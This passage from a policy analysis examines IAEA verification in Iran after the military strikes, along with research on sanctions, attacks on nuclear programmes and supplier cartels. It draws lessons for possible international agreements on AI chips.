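For the rest, the agency relies mainly on commercial satellite images. In early 2026, these images showed vehicles regularly moving around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of its highly enriched uranium. Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reported that inspectors did not know what the activity was. The agency also does not know exactly where the new Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

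The two sides disagree about who is responsible. Iran told the agency in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Iran's ambassador said that holding Iran responsible would blame the victim rather than the aggressor, according to the Iranian state outlet Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

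Both are partly right. Iran had been restricting inspectors since 2021, and it could let them back in now. But until the day the bombing began, inspectors could account for nearly all of the most dangerous uranium. Access collapsed after each attack and partly recovered in between. Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, likewise judges that the 2025 strikes did major damage to verification as well as to the nuclear programme.

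Force therefore delayed Iran's nuclear programme but left outsiders knowing less about it. Whether that was worthwhile depends on what has happened to the uranium, which nobody outside Iran can now check. Iran also worries about what inspections might reveal. It complained to the agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and asked for assurances that inspectors' information would stay confidential. Any state that expects to be bombed has a reason to withhold the locations of its facilities from inspectors, whether they hold centrifuges or AI chips.

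The damage has spread to the NPT. BASIC, a British security think tank, reports that the treaty's 2026 review conference ended without agreement, largely because members could not settle on how to describe Iran's obligations and violations.

### What wider studies have found

Five cases can't show how often each method works, but researchers have looked for patterns across many more. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) finds that since the late 1970s sanctions have failed to halt existing nuclear weapons programmes but have deterred other states from starting them. Most of this success is hard to see because deterred states never face sanctions.

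Suppose 20 governments are considering building nuclear weapons. The threat of sanctions stops 16, and the other four go ahead because they care least about trade with the United States. Sanctions then stop one of the four. Counting only the sanctions that were imposed gives a success rate of 25%, although 17 of the 20 governments gave up. In real cases, it is hard to know how many of the governments that gave up would have gone ahead without the threat, so researchers have to estimate this from states that were less exposed to American pressure.

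*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) finds that states with nuclear power are no more likely than others to seek or get nuclear weapons. Civilian programmes attract monitoring that can expose a weapons programme, and they make a state more vulnerable to sanctions. This gives some support to supplying China with chips under supervision, but sanctions work best on states that have not yet started a weapons programme, and China started developing AI long ago.

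There is less evidence on military strikes. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps compiled cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked another country's nuclear programme or seriously considered it. They found that states were more likely to do so if they had fought the target before, if its government was highly autocratic, or if the two countries' foreign policies diverged. These findings help predict which states will attack, but not whether an attack will prevent a bomb. Attackers choose their targets, so simply comparing bombed programmes with unbombed ones would be misleading. The strikes on Osirak and Iran suggest that an attacker can destroy a facility and still end up knowing less about what replaces it.

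Bas and Coe model a state that watches a rival's nuclear programme through imperfect intelligence. Without a deal, the state waits until the rival seems about to succeed and then attacks. Waiting avoids an unnecessary war if the programme stalls, but the rival may finish before the state notices.

An example with invented figures shows how much intelligence gathering matters here. Suppose a rival's nuclear programme has reached its last stage. Each year the watching state has some chance of noticing, and if it doesn't, the rival has a 50% chance of finishing the bomb that year. If the yearly chance of noticing is 30%, the watching state will be in time to act in 46% of cases. That rises to 75% of cases if the chance of noticing is 60%, and to 95% if it is 90%. If AI research went faster, so that the rival had an 80% chance of finishing each year, a watching state with a 60% chance of noticing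 would be in time in only 65% of cases.

Bas and Coe's model also allows for "mistaken" wars, in which a state attacks because it wrongly believes its rival is close to getting nuclear weapons, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. Better intelligence should reduce both kinds of error, but it doesn't give the stronger state a reason to offer a deal or keep one.

Enforcing the rules in one case may affect compliance in others. Kaplow (2014) argues that states look at an institution's record when deciding whether to comply, and finds strong support for this in data on violations of the nuclear non-proliferation regime. If states see others cheat, they have less reason to hold back. An AI agreement would begin without a record, so its first few disputes could strongly affect later compliance.

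Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons also depends on suppliers. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* finds that fewer countries can get what they need for a bomb when the suppliers of nuclear technology act as a cartel, and that competition between great powers makes a cartel harder to maintain. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank, warns in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* that this competition is already eroding the superpower cooperation on which non-proliferation was built. The market for advanced AI chips is still concentrated enough for a cartel. But as Chinese factories improve, the United States and China will increasingly compete for the same foreign customers, and each could win business by supplying a country that the other was trying to restrain.
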